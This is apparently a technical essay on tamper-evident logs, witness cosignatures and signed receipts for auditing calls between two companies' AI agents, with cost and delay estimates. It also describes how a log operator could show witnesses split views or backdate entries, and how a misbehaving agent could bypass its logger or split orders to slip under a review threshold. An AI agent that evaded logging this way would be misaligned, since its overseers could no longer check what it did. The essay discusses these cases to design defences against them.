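Cosignatures don't show that a log's entries are true or complete. A log could also show completely different trees to two separate sets of witnesses without anyone noticing, as Niels Möller (2022) pointed out on the Sigsum list, so readers who rely on different witnesses may see different histories. The supplier could send the tree with the $9,400 quote to witnesses 1 to 3 and the one with the $10,400 quote to witnesses 4 to 6. The manufacturer and the auditor would each get a tree head with three valid cosignatures, and every witness would have followed the rules.

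Möller suggested making this harder by hiding a witness's identity until it had cosigned, so that the log would have to commit to a tree before learning which witness was asking. The C2SP protocol doesn't allow this because the log contacts each witness by address.

A rule of 3 of 10 has this weakness even when both readers use the same list. Commenting on Valsorda's post, a user called agwa noted that if clients accept 3 of 10, monitors have to insist on at least 8. Any group of three and any group of eight must share at least one witness, and an honest witness won't cosign both trees. In general, if one reader requires *a* of *n* witnesses and the other requires *b*:

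```
witnesses that must cosign both trees ≥ a + b − n

a = 3, b = 3, n = 10:   none
a = 3, b = 8, n = 10:   at least 1
a = 6, b = 6, n = 10:   at least 2
```

Requiring more cosignatures makes it more likely that an outage will leave the log without a quorum. If each witness is online 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the rules compare as follows:

| Both readers require | Witnesses that must cheat for a split view | Time without a quorum |
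|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 73 minutes a week |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | about a millisecond a week |
| 6 of 10 | 2 | 39 seconds a week |
| 8 of 10 | 6 | 1.9 hours a week |

For two companies and their auditor, 6 of 10 looks like the best of these, if ten suitable witnesses exist. They should write the list of witnesses into their contract so that everyone checks the same cosignatures. If the log publishes as soon as it has three cosignatures, monitors need another way to get the rest. C2SP suggests a log could collect the extra cosignatures for them in the background, but C2SP hasn't settled on a method.

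The list should also leave out any witness that the log operator controls. Geomys runs both the keyserver and one of its three witnesses. It could cheat by having its own witness cosign two different trees, while Google's witness cosigned one and Mullvad's the other. Both trees would then meet the 2-of-3 rule. To prevent this, the rule would have to require both outside witnesses to cosign.

Old tree heads create a similar problem. Sigsum (2021) describes a log that gives a monitor an outdated tree head, so that the monitor sees a new entry much later, if at all. The monitor can't prove that the log or the witnesses did anything wrong. It can protect itself by rejecting tree heads whose cosignatures are too old, but this works only if the quorums overlap. With a 3-of-10 rule, the supplier could stop sending new tree heads to three of the witnesses and ask them to cosign the old one again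 every minute, which would give the old tree head fresh timestamps.

Witnesses also shut down, which can make old evidence unusable. In *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, mchack-work describes a hardware security key whose proof of authenticity depends on a cosignature from one witness. The witness later goes offline, the developers remove it from their policy, and a customer who then buys the key can't verify it. An invoice dispute could have the same problem months after the call. While the log is still online, the companies can get a new tree head cosigned by their current witnesses and rebuild the old entries' inclusion proofs against it. They should do this before they drop a witness from their list.

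## Recording a call on both sides when two operators are involved

Cosigned tree heads commit each company to what its own log contained at a given time. But a call between companies involves two logs, and the companies have to decide whether the call waits for logging and what to do when the logs disagree. Reid and colleagues include a shared tamper-evident log, and records that each participant signs for its own agents' actions, among the foundational controls for agents that work across organisations. They add that a signature proves only that the participant committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened.

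The two companies could record the valve purchase in three ways. The supplier could hold back its quote until the call is logged, both sides could sign receipts and log them afterwards, or each company could keep a private log and send out only its tree heads. In every case, the manufacturer's agent picks a random call identifier, and each message carries its own salt. Each company writes a small record with the identifier and separate digests of the request and reply, then logs the record or its digest.

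### Holding the quote until the log has cosignatures

If the call waits for the logs, it goes like this:

1. The manufacturer's agent sends its request for 200 valves.
2. The supplier's agent works out a price of $9,400 but doesn't send it yet.
3. The supplier's log adds an entry for the request and the quote, signs a tree head and collects cosignatures.
4. The supplier sends the quote with its inclusion proof and the cosigned tree head.
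5. The manufacturer checks the proof and logs the exchange in its own log.
6. Once a cosigned tree head covers that entry too, the manufacturer's agent places the order.

By the time the manufacturer sees the price, the supplier can't change the logged quote to $10,400 without the witnesses noticing. But waiting for both logs delays the quote. The manufacturer can't log it before receiving it, so the two waits come one after the other. If both logs use a ten-second timer and cosigning takes a second, each wait averages about six seconds, and together they add about 12 seconds. The order is a separate call with its own waits.

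An outage at either log also stops trade between the two operators. If each log meets Sunlight's target of 99.5% availability, outages could stop trade for up to about 100 minutes a week.

Waiting doesn't prove delivery either. If the connection drops during step 4, the supplier's log has a quote that the manufacturer never received. Alshammari and Bahsi built the closest thing to this design, a prototype that logs a message's digest, gets a proof and a signed tree head, and saves all the evidence before returning its output. Some of its checks run after it logs the digest, so a request it rejects can still have an entry. A supplier using this design would need a second entry to record the outcome.

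The prototype rejected all 17 faulty cases in one set of tests, but the messages came from synthetic healthcare workflows. The witness also ran in the same process as the log, under the same administrator. The tests therefore don't show how long independent witnesses would take to reply.

### Signing receipts first and logging them later

With receipts, the call doesn't have to wait for a log:

1. The manufacturer's agent signs its request and sends it.
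2. The supplier's agent checks the signature, works out its quote and signs a receipt containing the digests of the request and the quote.
3. It immediately returns the quote and the receipt.
4. The manufacturer's agent checks the receipt, signs one of its own for the quote, sends it back and carries on.
5. Both logs add the receipts in their next batches.

After step 3, the manufacturer can prove that the supplier's key signed a $9,400 quote, but not yet where that quote came in the sequence. Until a cosigned tree head covers the receipt, the supplier could sign a second quote and backdate it. Each company should log the other's receipt along with its own, so that a disk failure on one side doesn't destroy the evidence.

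The supplier signs first, so the manufacturer could receive the supplier's receipt and never send its own. That matters little for a quote, which mainly commits the supplier. For an order, the supplier can insist on the manufacturer's signature before shipping.

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, describes a similar exchange, also using a purchasing agent as an example. The caller's signed request names the company it is for and the period in which it is valid. The called company checks the caller's identity, applies its own rules and signs a statement of the outcome, which can be a refusal. Each side then acknowledges the other's statement, confirming receipt but not agreement. If the caller can't sign requests, the called company may still go ahead, but it must mark the record as weaker evidence.

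### What Sello measured and what it leaves open

Sello, which Figuera proposed in May 2026, has only the called side write receipts, so that an agent's owner doesn't have to rely on the agent's own records. The manufacturer's agent presents an access token that contains the manufacturer's public encryption key. The supplier's service checks the token issuer's signature and carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt with the manufacturer's key, signs the package and submits it to a public log. The issuer's signature prevents a hacked agent from substituting another key, which would make the receipts unreadable to the manufacturer.

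Figuera timed the cryptography on an Apple laptop, using a mock log that ran inside the same program. In ten runs of 1,000 receipts, a 467-byte receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 milliseconds to check. Checking 100,000 receipts in bulk would take about 32 seconds of processor time. At 0.45 milliseconds each, creating one receipt for every call in the medium load would use about five processor cores. The cryptography is therefore unlikely to be the bottleneck in a design like this.

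The tests didn't measure submission delay, which Figuera says depends on the log. Figuera recommends replying to the agent immediately and submitting the receipt in the background, but the delay can make Sello reject genuine receipts if the supplier cancels a stolen key. A thief could write any time in a receipt, so Sello uses the time the log added it to decide whether it predates the cancellation. If the supplier cancelled the key at 14:05, Sello would reject a genuine receipt from 14:02 that waited in a queue until 14:06.

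Missing receipts are a harder problem because an owner who sees an empty log can't tell whether the agent was idle or using services that don't issue receipts. Figuera suggests having chosen services issue receipts at regular intervals even when the agent hasn't called them, so that the owner would notice a gap. But whoever runs the agent could block those receipts too, and Sello doesn't implement the idea.

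A search for receipts can also miss some, as a search of any index can. The log operator could withhold them, the index might not cover the hash of the access token that the owner searches by, or the owner might search the wrong log. Figuera gives three possible remedies:

- The log operator signs a statement that the results are complete up to a given tree size.
- The owner downloads the whole log and searches it locally.
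- Services submit each receipt to several logs, and the owner searches them all.

Sello's first version guarantees none of these. Two companies that keep their own records have a simpler option. The supplier can return the receipt with the quote, and the manufacturer can check its receipts against its own list of calls.

Sello also needs a different identifier for each call to distinguish calls that are otherwise identical. To prevent a service from replaying old events, Sello counts receipts as one event if they have the same signing key, token, action, hashes and time to the second. If a purchasing agent mistakenly placed the same order twice in the same second and got identical replies, the owner would see only one order.

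xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, has both sides sign the same record instead. The called agent writes it and sends it to the caller, who should check that it matches a call it really made. If the caller declines to sign, the record goes out with one signature. This is tidier when the companies agree, but less useful in a price dispute, because it leaves one version and a missing signature instead of each side's signed version. Two signatures also don't prove that both sides observed everything in the record, or that they didn't collude.

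### Keeping private logs and sending out tree heads

In the last design, no entry leaves the company that wrote it:

1. Each company adds a digest of every record to its own private log as soon as the record exists.
2. At a fixed interval, it signs a tree head and gets its witnesses to cosign it.
3. In a dispute, the company produces the record and its inclusion proof.

The valve call goes through without delay. The Checkpointed Local Log, an August 2026 draft by Mih, sets rules for this kind of log. Mih objects to registering every record with a central log because it adds cost and delay, and because companies won't publish private content to a log they don't control.

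The cost argument looks weak, because Mih gives no figures for it and Google's free-tier test machine could take more than 1,500 entries a second. Delay matters only if the call has to wait to be logged. Privacy is a better reason, although salted digests already hide the content. A private log also lets a company keep recording when an outside service is down.

A tree head in this format contains the following fields, shown here with invented values:

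```
kind              cll-checkpoint
log_size          48210
commitment        hashes covering all 48,210 entries
prev_size         48195
prev_commitment   the same field from the previous tree head
issued_at         2026-09-14T14:03:00Z
cadence           60
```

The last field gives the maximum time between tree heads, in seconds, so that witnesses can tell when one is missing. If the supplier sets it to 60 seconds and its witnesses take five seconds to cosign a tree head, the supplier has about 65 seconds to backdate an entry.

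The draft doesn't require companies to publish tree heads, but those that do must publish them at the interval they declare and name their witnesses, which must be independent. They also can't make claims that extend past the last witnessed tree head. If that tree head covers 48,210 entries and the $9,400 quote came five entries later, the supplier can't yet present the quote as witnessed.

The draft's continuity rule may be too strict. Each tree head refers to the previous one, and a witness must reject a tree head if the one it refers to isn't the last one the witness accepted. The witness must treat the mismatch as evidence that someone altered the log, "never as an error to be retried". But a witness that was offline for one tree head would see the same mismatch when an honest log sent the next. The supplier would have to resend the missed tree heads in order, and the draft doesn't explain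 how. C2SP's witness protocol avoids this because the log builds its proof from whatever tree size the witness last saw.

Mih acknowledges the usual limits on false and missing entries, and adds that witnessing can't show that the supplier has no other log. The witnesses can't provide the quote either, because they never had it. The supplier has to produce the entry and its proof, and may not want to if they hurt its case. The manufacturer should ask for the proof soon after the call, before any dispute arises.

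### Using the other company as a witness

The manufacturer and the supplier can witness each other's logs. Each has a strong reason not to help the other cheat it. The extra traffic is manageable. A supplier that sent a tree head to each of 5,000 customers every minute would make about 83 requests a second. But every customer would learn how many entries the supplier added each minute.

Customers can't protect each other this way, because the supplier could still show each of them a different tree. An auditor would also have no protection if the manufacturer and the supplier agreed to rewrite a deal. At least one outside witness should therefore cosign every tree head.

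A new customer's first cosignature is also weak evidence. *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft for logs that follow individual agents, explains that a witness with no earlier tree head for comparison can't detect whether the log has already rewritten its history. Under the draft, verifiers should not treat that first tree head as witnessed.

### Choosing between the designs

The designs leave the manufacturer in different positions at the moment its agent can act on the quote:

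| Design | Added wait | What the manufacturer has | What the supplier can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for cosignatures | About 12 s | The quote and a cosigned proof from the supplier's log | Nothing in the logged quote |
| Receipt first | About 1 ms | The quote with the supplier's signature | Its place in the supplier's log, until the next cosigned tree head |
| Local logs alone | Almost none | An unsigned copy of the quote | The supplier's whole entry, until the next cosigned tree head |

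The wait for receipts is based on Sello's timings and leaves out the network.

The companies could also combine the designs by exchanging receipts on every call, keeping the receipts' digests in private logs, and waiting for cosignatures only before orders above an agreed amount. That seems better than using one design for everything, because a stock check doesn't need a 12-second wait, and a private log without receipts leaves the two companies with unsigned copies that either could have written.

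### Matching the two records

The manufacturer and the supplier reconcile their logs at the end of each day by exchanging their records of the calls between them, along with the inclusion proofs. They match the records by call identifier and compare the digests. With a 16-byte identifier and two digests, each record takes 80 bytes, so the records for 200,000 calls would take 16 MB. The companies should leave out calls from the last few minutes, because one log may not include them yet.

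Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, recommends matching in both directions. Going through only the manufacturer's list would miss any call that the manufacturer left out. The results suggest different explanations:

| Manufacturer's record | Supplier's record | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Same request, same reply | Both logged the same messages |
| Request and reply | Same request, different reply | Different encodings, a change in transit, or a false record |
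| Request only | Request and reply | The reply got lost, or one side's record is false |
| Request only | Nothing | The request got lost, the supplier failed to log it, or the manufacturer never sent it |
| Nothing | Request and reply | The manufacturer's agent bypassed its logger, someone used its credentials, or the supplier invented the call |

Mih's bilateral draft calls a record without a counterpart an orphan. It distinguishes requests whose delivery the caller can't confirm, those that arrived but weren't signed in time, and those that the other side refused to sign. The draft treats a logged orphan as evidence that the caller attempted the call. That seems too generous without proof of delivery, since the caller could log a request it never sent.

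A missing record doesn't prove wrongdoing. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record shows who sent the unlogged email. In another example, a server log disappears during a storage migration, and an auditor can't tell whether a missing approval ever existed.

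The second record needs to come from a different party than the first. Zhao cites a test in which an agent's software kept its own log. Checking that log's hash chain revealed none of the 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

Companies also have to hash the right fields. The April version of a draft on access decisions, *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), defines a shared reference for matching two parties' receipts. It hashes the agent's identity, the type of action, the permission required and the time, but not the price, so two receipts could match even if one recorded $9,400 and the other $10,400. Both sides would also have to use exactly the same timestamp for the references to match. A reference like this can replace the call identifier, but the companies still need to compare digests of the messages.

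### Working through the disputed quote

Suppose reconciliation turns up this pair of records, with invented digests cut short:

| Call 5f2e91c7 | Manufacturer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of request | 3ab8… | 3ab8… |
| Digest of reply | 8c1f… | e07a… |
| First cosigned tree head | 14:02:19 | 14:02:13 |

The request digests match, so both records are about the same request. Both tree heads are three weeks older than the invoice, so neither company changed its record after the dispute began. The auditor asks each company for its copy of the reply, including the salt. The manufacturer's copy has a price of $9,400 and hashes to 8c1f…, while the supplier's has $10,400 and hashes to e07a…. If both copies had shown $9,400, the hash mismatch would probably have been caused by encoding.

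Nobody can tell from the two logs alone which price the supplier sent. The supplier's software may have sent one price and logged another, the manufacturer may have logged a false reply, or something between them may have changed the message. But if the manufacturer has a receipt for 8c1f… with the supplier's signature, the supplier's key signed the $9,400 quote. The supplier would then have to argue that someone stole the key or that its signing software malfunctioned.

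If there is no receipt, the auditor can look at the order that followed. Suppose the manufacturer's agent included in the order the digest of the quote it was accepting, 8c1f…, and both logs have the same digest for that order. In that case, the supplier received an acceptance of a quote that didn't match its own record and shipped the valves anyway. That doesn't prove what the supplier quoted, but it makes the $10,400 invoice much harder to defend.

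The supplier's software could have caught this at the time. Mih's bilateral draft requires the called side to reject a request whose digest differs from its own record. If the companies applied the same rule to the quote named in an order, they would find the $1,000 discrepancy within seconds. Comparing records would not reveal a false one that both companies agreed to write.

### The other drafts, and whether anyone uses them

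Both of Mih's drafts, like those by xkumakichi, Emirdag and the others below, are individual Internet-Drafts, which are not standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. But the IETF published the general SCITT architecture and its receipt format as RFCs in June 2026.

Most of the other agent drafts record only one side of a call. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), the June version of the Acta draft, covers decisions to allow or refuse access. Birkholz and colleagues define a format for a whole agent session, in a version that expired in August. *COGITATOR Witness Protocol* (G, 2026) reduces an agent's entire run to one hash, but its "witness" is the record itself, not an independent cosigner.

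Emirdag's draft comes closer to a two-party design because an independent custodian keeps the records of material actions. The custodian must reject any record that arrives more than 300 seconds after its capture. An outage longer than five minutes could therefore leave genuine records that nobody can register.

None of these sources reports a deployment in which two independent companies record the same calls. Figuera puts Sello's adoption at zero and says services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The message formats in Mih's bilateral draft aren't final yet, so two companies couldn't build compatible software from the draft alone. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) has the receiving organisation log each allowed action, but tests this in a simulation.

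*The Agent Record* describes a production system in which one registry serves more than 600 agents and publishes tree heads every five minutes. As of August, no independent developer had rebuilt its verifier from the specification. A review of the existing code found an arithmetic error that let attackers forge proofs for logs with more than 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) entries. A log taking 10,000 entries a second would pass that size in five days.

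Signed receipts between companies aren't new. Mih points to AS2 and AS4, older standards for business messages, which let a recipient sign for what it received but don't record what it then did with the message. Figuera suggests that regulators could require agent receipts, or that payment systems could pay only services that issue them. A large buyer could also require them in its supply contracts.

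## Calculating the cost and delay of logging every inter-agent call

A buyer that put such a clause in its contracts would raise its suppliers' costs, and should know by how much. At current cloud prices, the cost of logging depends more on how many logs the companies run than on how many calls they make, unless each log is very busy.

### Prices and assumptions

Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* calculates example bills at $0.020 per gigabyte per month for storage, $5 per million files written, $0.40 per million files read and $0.12 per gigabyte sent out, or $0.08 for traffic above 10 TB a month. Cloudflare's *Pricing* lists $0.015 per gigabyte per month for storage, $4.50 per million files written and $0.36 per million files read, with no charge for data leaving its storage service.

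This estimate uses the price of AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs, as a stand-in for the price of a server. An example on AWS's pricing page, *Amazon S3*, lists Lambda at $0.0000167 for each gigabyte of memory per second. This is probably too high, because software that runs all day usually costs less on an ordinary virtual machine. Valsorda says in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* that a server with four cores and 2 GB of memory is enough.

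A log or witness can keep its signing key in a managed key service, which signs on request. An example in Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service pricing* works out to $3 per million signatures, and a similar AWS example for an elliptic-curve key works out to $15 per million. Quantum-resistant signatures may cost more.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Logs | 100 at the small load, 10,000 at the medium and large loads |
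| Tree heads | One every 10 seconds per log |
| Witnesses | 10 per log, of which 6 must cosign |
| Tree head signatures | ML-DSA-44, at $3 per million |
| Log entry | 512-byte record plus a 32-byte hash |
| Payload | 10 kB per call, which each company keeps, packed 256 to a file |
| Retention | 12 months for entries, payloads and receipts |
| Monitors | 2 per log, each reading every entry |
| Server | 2 GB of memory per log, at the Lambda price |
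| Receipts | Three signed messages of 467 bytes per call, with keys on the company's own machines |
| Storage and network | Google Cloud's prices, with $0.12 for every gigabyte sent |

The calculation leaves out staff, taxes, free allowances and the software that connects agents to the log. A company that runs its own log could easily spend more on staff than on everything in the table.

### Adding up the bill

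Some costs are the same however many calls a log records. For one log, they come to $3.39 a day:

| Daily cost of one log | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Server | 2 GB × 86,400 s × $0.0000167 | $2.89 |
| Signatures by the log and ten witnesses | 8,640 × 11 × $3 per million | $0.29 |
| Tree heads, partial tiles and partial bundles | 8,640 × 3 files × $5 per million | $0.13 |
| Traffic to and from witnesses | 8,640 × 10 × 8 kB × $0.12 per GB | $0.08 |

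The rest grows with the number of calls. These figures cover both companies' sides of a million calls:

| Cost per million calls | Working | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Payloads | 20 GB × 12 months × $0.020, plus $0.04 for writing | $4.84 |
| Two monitors | 2.2 GB × $0.12, plus $0.01 for requests | $0.27 |
| Log storage | 1.09 GB × 12 months × $0.020 | $0.26 |
| Full tiles and entry bundles | 15,625 files × $5 per million | $0.08 |
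| **Local logs** | | **$5.45** |
| Extra for receipts | Processor time $0.07, network $0.17, storage $0.67 | $0.91 |
| Extra for waiting | 24 kB of proof and signatures per call × $0.12 per GB | $2.88 |

The last row is large because the supplier sends each quote with a cosigned tree head. The log's signature and the six cosignatures each take about 3.2 kB in the protocol's text encoding, and the inclusion proof adds about 1 kB.

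For the receipt-first design, the whole calculation fits on one line:

```
dollars a day = 3.39 × number of logs + 6.36 × millions of calls
```

Dividing by the number of calls gives the cost per million calls for each design:

| Load | Local logs | Receipt first | Wait for cosignatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $73 | $74 | $76 |
| Medium | $39 | $40 | $42 |
| Large | $5.80 | $6.70 | $8.70 |

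At the medium load, receipt-first logging costs about $40,000 a day, or four thousandths of a cent per call and $1,470 a year for each of the 10,000 companies. At the large load, it costs $670,000 a day, or about $24,500 a year per company.

Servers make up most of the cost at the small and medium loads, because each log receives only one or two entries a second and its server is nearly idle. At the large load, payload storage makes up most of the cost. A company has to log about a million calls a day before its share of the per-call costs matches the fixed cost of its log.

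Partial files have a similar effect on the number of writes. Full tiles and entry bundles account for about 180 writes a second at the medium load, but new tree heads and the partial files that go with them add another 3,000.

Hashing costs almost nothing. Even *Agent Flight Recorder*'s Python prototype, at a median of 48 microseconds per event, would use less than a cent's worth of processor time per million calls. Its blockchain anchoring, at the projected $2.30 per 100,000 events, would cost $46 for both sides of a million calls, compared with less than $4 for the signatures and witness traffic at the medium load.

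### What existing logs cost to run

Geomys runs a certificate log called Tuscolo on one server for $10,000 a year, which covers hardware, data-centre space and bandwidth. A half-year log can grow to about two billion entries. If Tuscolo filled one every six months, each million entries would cost $2.50, and each million calls would cost $5 at two entries per call.

The server is much bigger than the job requires. Valsorda (2026) reports in *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats* that in April it used two cores, 300 MB of memory, about 250 megabits a second and 260 GiB of disk. By June the log had grown to 314 GiB and was sending out 400 to 800 megabits a second. These figures support assuming a 2 GB server even for the large load, where each log would take about 230 entries a second.

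But $10,000 a year is about eight times the fixed cost assumed here. If each of the 10,000 companies bought a server like Tuscolo's, the medium load would cost about $285 per million calls instead of $40.

Bandwidth makes a public log expensive to run in the cloud. At $0.08 per gigabyte, sending out 400 to 800 megabits a second for a year would cost $126,000 to $252,000, or up to 25 times Tuscolo's entire budget. Geomys avoids this cost by renting space and bandwidth in a data centre. A private log with two monitors doesn't have this problem, but a supplier that opened its log to thousands of customers might.

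The older database-backed logs cost far more. Aas says the annual cloud bill for Let's Encrypt's older logs was "approaching seven figures", with the database as the biggest contributor. Merklemap disputes this, calculating that 20 TB of database storage costs $27,600 a year at AWS's published rate and that the whole database setup shouldn't cost more than $100,000 to $200,000. Data transfer could explain some of the difference. Operators of older logs reported traffic of 1 to 2 gigabits a second, which would cost $315,000 to $631,000 a year at $0.08 per gigabyte, though Let's Encrypt may not have paid that price. McPherrin expected Let's Encrypt's tile-based logs to cost more than Valsorda's but far less than the old ones.

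### Delay for one call and for twenty

An agent often needs the answer to one call before it can make the next, so delays add up. This table compares the designs for a single call and for a chain of 20 dependent calls:

| Design | Added to one call | Added to 20 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Local logs | 0.1 ms | 2 ms |
| Receipt first | 0.7 to 1.5 ms | 15 to 29 ms |
| Wait, with one-second timers | 3 s | 1 minute |
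| Wait, with ten-second timers | 12 s | 4 minutes |

The receipt figures are processor times from Figuera's tests. Creating and checking one receipt takes 0.73 milliseconds, and also signing and checking the request about doubles that. In the slowest 1% of cases, creating a receipt took at least 1.5 milliseconds and checking one took at least 1.0. Even if all 20 receipts were that slow, they would add only about 50 milliseconds to the chain.

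The waits include both logs and allow one second at each for cosignatures. With ten-second timers, the actual delay depends on how the two timers line up. If every call takes two seconds and goes to the same supplier, each is delayed by either 8 or 18 seconds, so the chain takes between 2 minutes 40 seconds and 6 minutes longer, with an average of 4 minutes.

Slow storage can add to this delay. In Transparency.dev's tests, a free-tier machine using Google's managed MySQL database accepted about 2,000 entries a second and added each to the tree in 0.64 seconds on average. A log on hard disks took 6 seconds on average. Two logs that slow would add 12 seconds to a call before any witness had signed.

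Waiting also uses memory. With ten-second timers at the medium load, about 139,000 calls would be waiting at any moment. If each kept a program with half a gigabyte of memory running for 12 seconds, waiting would cost $100 per million calls at the Lambda price, more than twice the cost of the logging.

When the cost of idle memory is included, the wait design is cheaper with one-second timers than with ten-second ones, at $112 per million calls instead of $142. One-second timers raise the logging cost from $42 to $87, because each log needs ten times as many signatures and partial files, but they cut the memory cost from $100 to $25. Software that saves its state and shuts down while it waits would avoid most of the memory cost, which would make the ten-second timer cheaper. The one-second timer also puts ten times the load on each witness.

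### Comparing logging with the call itself

Whether $40 per million calls is expensive depends on the cost of the service that handles them. In AWS's Lambda example, a program that uses half a gigabyte of memory for one second per request costs $8.55 per million requests. Logging would cost nearly five times as much at the medium load and slightly less than $8.55 at the large load. For simple calls such as stock checks, a dedicated log could cost more than the service it records.

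Logging adds little to the cost of calls that need a language model. Salesforce's figures imply about 7,500 tokens per unit of agent work. If a call used that many and the model cost $1 per million tokens, a million calls would cost $7,500, and logging at the medium load would add about 0.5%. Model prices vary widely, but the price would have to fall to about half a cent per million tokens for logging to cost as much as the model.

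The same comparison gives a different result for delay. If each call takes two seconds, a chain of 20 takes 40 seconds without logging. Receipts add less than 0.1% to that. Waiting for cosignatures makes the chain take 1 minute 40 seconds with one-second timers, or 4 minutes 40 seconds with ten-second timers. If each call took only 0.3 seconds, the chain would take 6 seconds without logging and over a minute with cosignatures, even with one-second timers.

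A person who asked an agent to compare suppliers might accept an extra minute, but a customer in a chat window probably wouldn't. Overnight jobs could take an extra four minutes without trouble, so the wait design could suit them even though it is too slow for general use.

### Changing the assumptions

Starting from the medium load with receipts, at $40 per million calls, changing one assumption at a time gives:

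| Change | Cost per million calls |
|---|---|
| Bare digests in place of 512-byte records | $40 |
| Three witnesses in place of ten | $38 |
| A tree head every minute | $36 |
| A tree head every second | $85 |
| 100 kB payloads | $83 |
| Seven years' retention | $75 |
| Receipts signed by a key service | $49 (Google Cloud) or $85 (AWS) |
| 100 shared logs | $6.70 |
| One million logs | $3,400 |

Entry size greatly affects the size of the log but hardly affects the bill, because 512-byte records are already small compared with the payloads. Digests save less than 50 cents per million calls, so companies should choose them for privacy and easy copying rather than to save money.

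The number of logs affects cost the most. If a million companies each had one log, each would log only 2,000 calls a day but still pay about $1,240 a year. Logging would then cost $3,400 per million calls, adding 45% to the assumed model cost. A business with 100 calls a day would pay more than three cents per call, which might be acceptable for purchase orders but is hard to justify for price checks.

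Sharing logs would avoid most of this cost. If the companies used 100 logs between them, the fixed costs at the medium load would fall from $34 to 34 cents per million calls. Each log would receive about 230 entries a second, fewer than the roughly 300 a second that existing certificate logs receive. Companies that want separate logs could run many of them on one server, which would remove most of the server cost but leave the witness traffic unchanged.

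Receipt signing is the easiest place to overspend. A million calls need three million signatures. Making and checking them on the companies' own machines takes about seven cents' worth of processor time, but AWS's key service would charge $45. At the large load, the service would cost $4.5 million a day, nearly seven times the cost of everything else. To avoid most of that charge, a company can keep a long-term key in the service and use it once a day to certify a short-lived key on its own server. The server then signs receipts with the short-lived key. Someone who broke into the server could still forge receipts until that key expired.

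If a company saved every payload as its own file, writing the files would cost $10 per million calls across both sides, twice as much as storing them for a year. Packing 256 payloads into each file cuts the writing cost to four cents per million calls.

Moving old data to a cheaper storage class can lower the cost. Google Cloud's example price for Coldline, a class for rarely read data, is $0.007 per gigabyte per month, with a minimum charge of 90 days. At that price, a year of payload storage would cost $1.68 per million calls instead of $4.80. But AWS bills any file in its infrequent-access class as at least 128 KB, so an 8 KB hash tile would cost as much as a file 16 times its size. A full bundle of 512-byte records is exactly 128 KB, so the minimum doesn't raise its cost. A company that archives a closed log on AWS should combine the hash tiles into larger files first.

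Monitors can also waste money by reading entries one at a time. Fetching two million entries separately would cost a monitor $0.80 in request charges, compared with less than a cent for the same entries in bundles and tiles. Speed is the bigger problem. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* reports that scanning the old version of Sigstore's log was about 50 times slower than the log's growth, so the scan could never catch up. With tiles, reading is about 100 times faster and one worker can keep up.

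### Waiting only before actions that are hard to undo

Under a mixed policy, the agent exchanges receipts on every call but waits for a cosigned tree head only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as paying money, placing a large order or deleting data.

In the valve purchase, the manufacturer's agent might make 19 calls to compare prices and delivery dates, then place one order. Waiting only before the order adds 12 seconds to the chain, compared with 4 minutes if the agent waits before all 20 calls. If agents wait on one call in 100, the average delay across all calls is 0.12 seconds, and sending the proofs costs about three cents per million calls.

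The single wait also protects earlier calls, because a tree head covers every earlier entry in the log. The agent still needs to check that each receipt it relies on reached the log, because a background submission can fail unnoticed.

The manufacturer can cut the wait further, to about six seconds, by relying only on its own log. This is half as long as waiting for both logs. The manufacturer already holds the supplier's signed receipt for the $9,400 quote, so a cosigned tree head from that log proves that the supplier had signed the quote by then. The supplier can wait for its own log after the order arrives and before it ships the valves, when a few seconds make no difference.

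Changes to an agent's authority need the same treatment as payments. If a buyer cuts its agent's spending limit during a negotiation, the agent should pause until a cosigned tree head covers the change, then check the new limit before it accepts anything.

A fixed dollar threshold for each order is easy to get around. If orders above $1,000 must wait, a misbehaving agent, or a counterparty that controls the timing, could split a $9,400 order into ten orders of $940. A better rule limits the total value of orders that no cosigned tree head covers yet. With a limit of $1,000, the first $940 order could go ahead immediately, but the second would have to wait for a tree head that covers the first. The company can set the limit at the amount it is willing to lose between one cosigned tree head and the next.

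The order value above which an agent should wait for cosignatures depends on how often someone would exploit the gap left by not waiting. If a 12-second wait costs a hundredth of a cent in idle memory and one in a million unprotected orders loses its full value, the wait would pay for itself on orders above $100. Both numbers are guesses, and a delay that loses a sale costs much more than memory. The choice is easier for a company where a person approves large orders, because the log can collect cosignatures while the person reads the order.

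### What is exposed in the gap

With ten-second timers and one second for cosigning, an entry waits six seconds on average for its cosigned tree head and 11 at most. At any moment, about 700 entries are unprotected at the small load, 139,000 at the medium load and 13.9 million at the large load. Each of the 10,000 companies at the medium load has about 14 unprotected entries on average.

During those seconds, the supplier could sign a $10,400 quote and log it ahead of the $9,400 one. The manufacturer would still have its receipt, so the two companies would have two signed quotes and disagree about which came last.

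An intruder who takes over the supplier's server can alter the same few seconds of unprotected history. Cosignatures don't make entries written after the break-in more reliable, because the intruder controls what the log receives and may also be able to sign receipts.

The gap can also last much longer than 11 seconds. Valsorda (2024), in *Rome2024h2, Rome2025h1, and Rome2025h2 downtime incident report*, describes a hardware fault that took a single-server test log offline for a little over four hours. A service with Atlassian's traffic would handle about 833,000 calls in four hours. If every call had to wait for the log, none could finish during the outage. Under the mixed policy, most would go ahead with receipts, and a log that accepts 1,500 entries a second would clear the backlog about ten minutes after it came back.

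Orders and payments would still stop, which is the purpose of the policy but may be more than a business can accept. Certificate logs have a target of 99% uptime over three months, which allows nearly 22 hours of downtime. A company that can't stop taking orders for that long needs a second log ready to take over.

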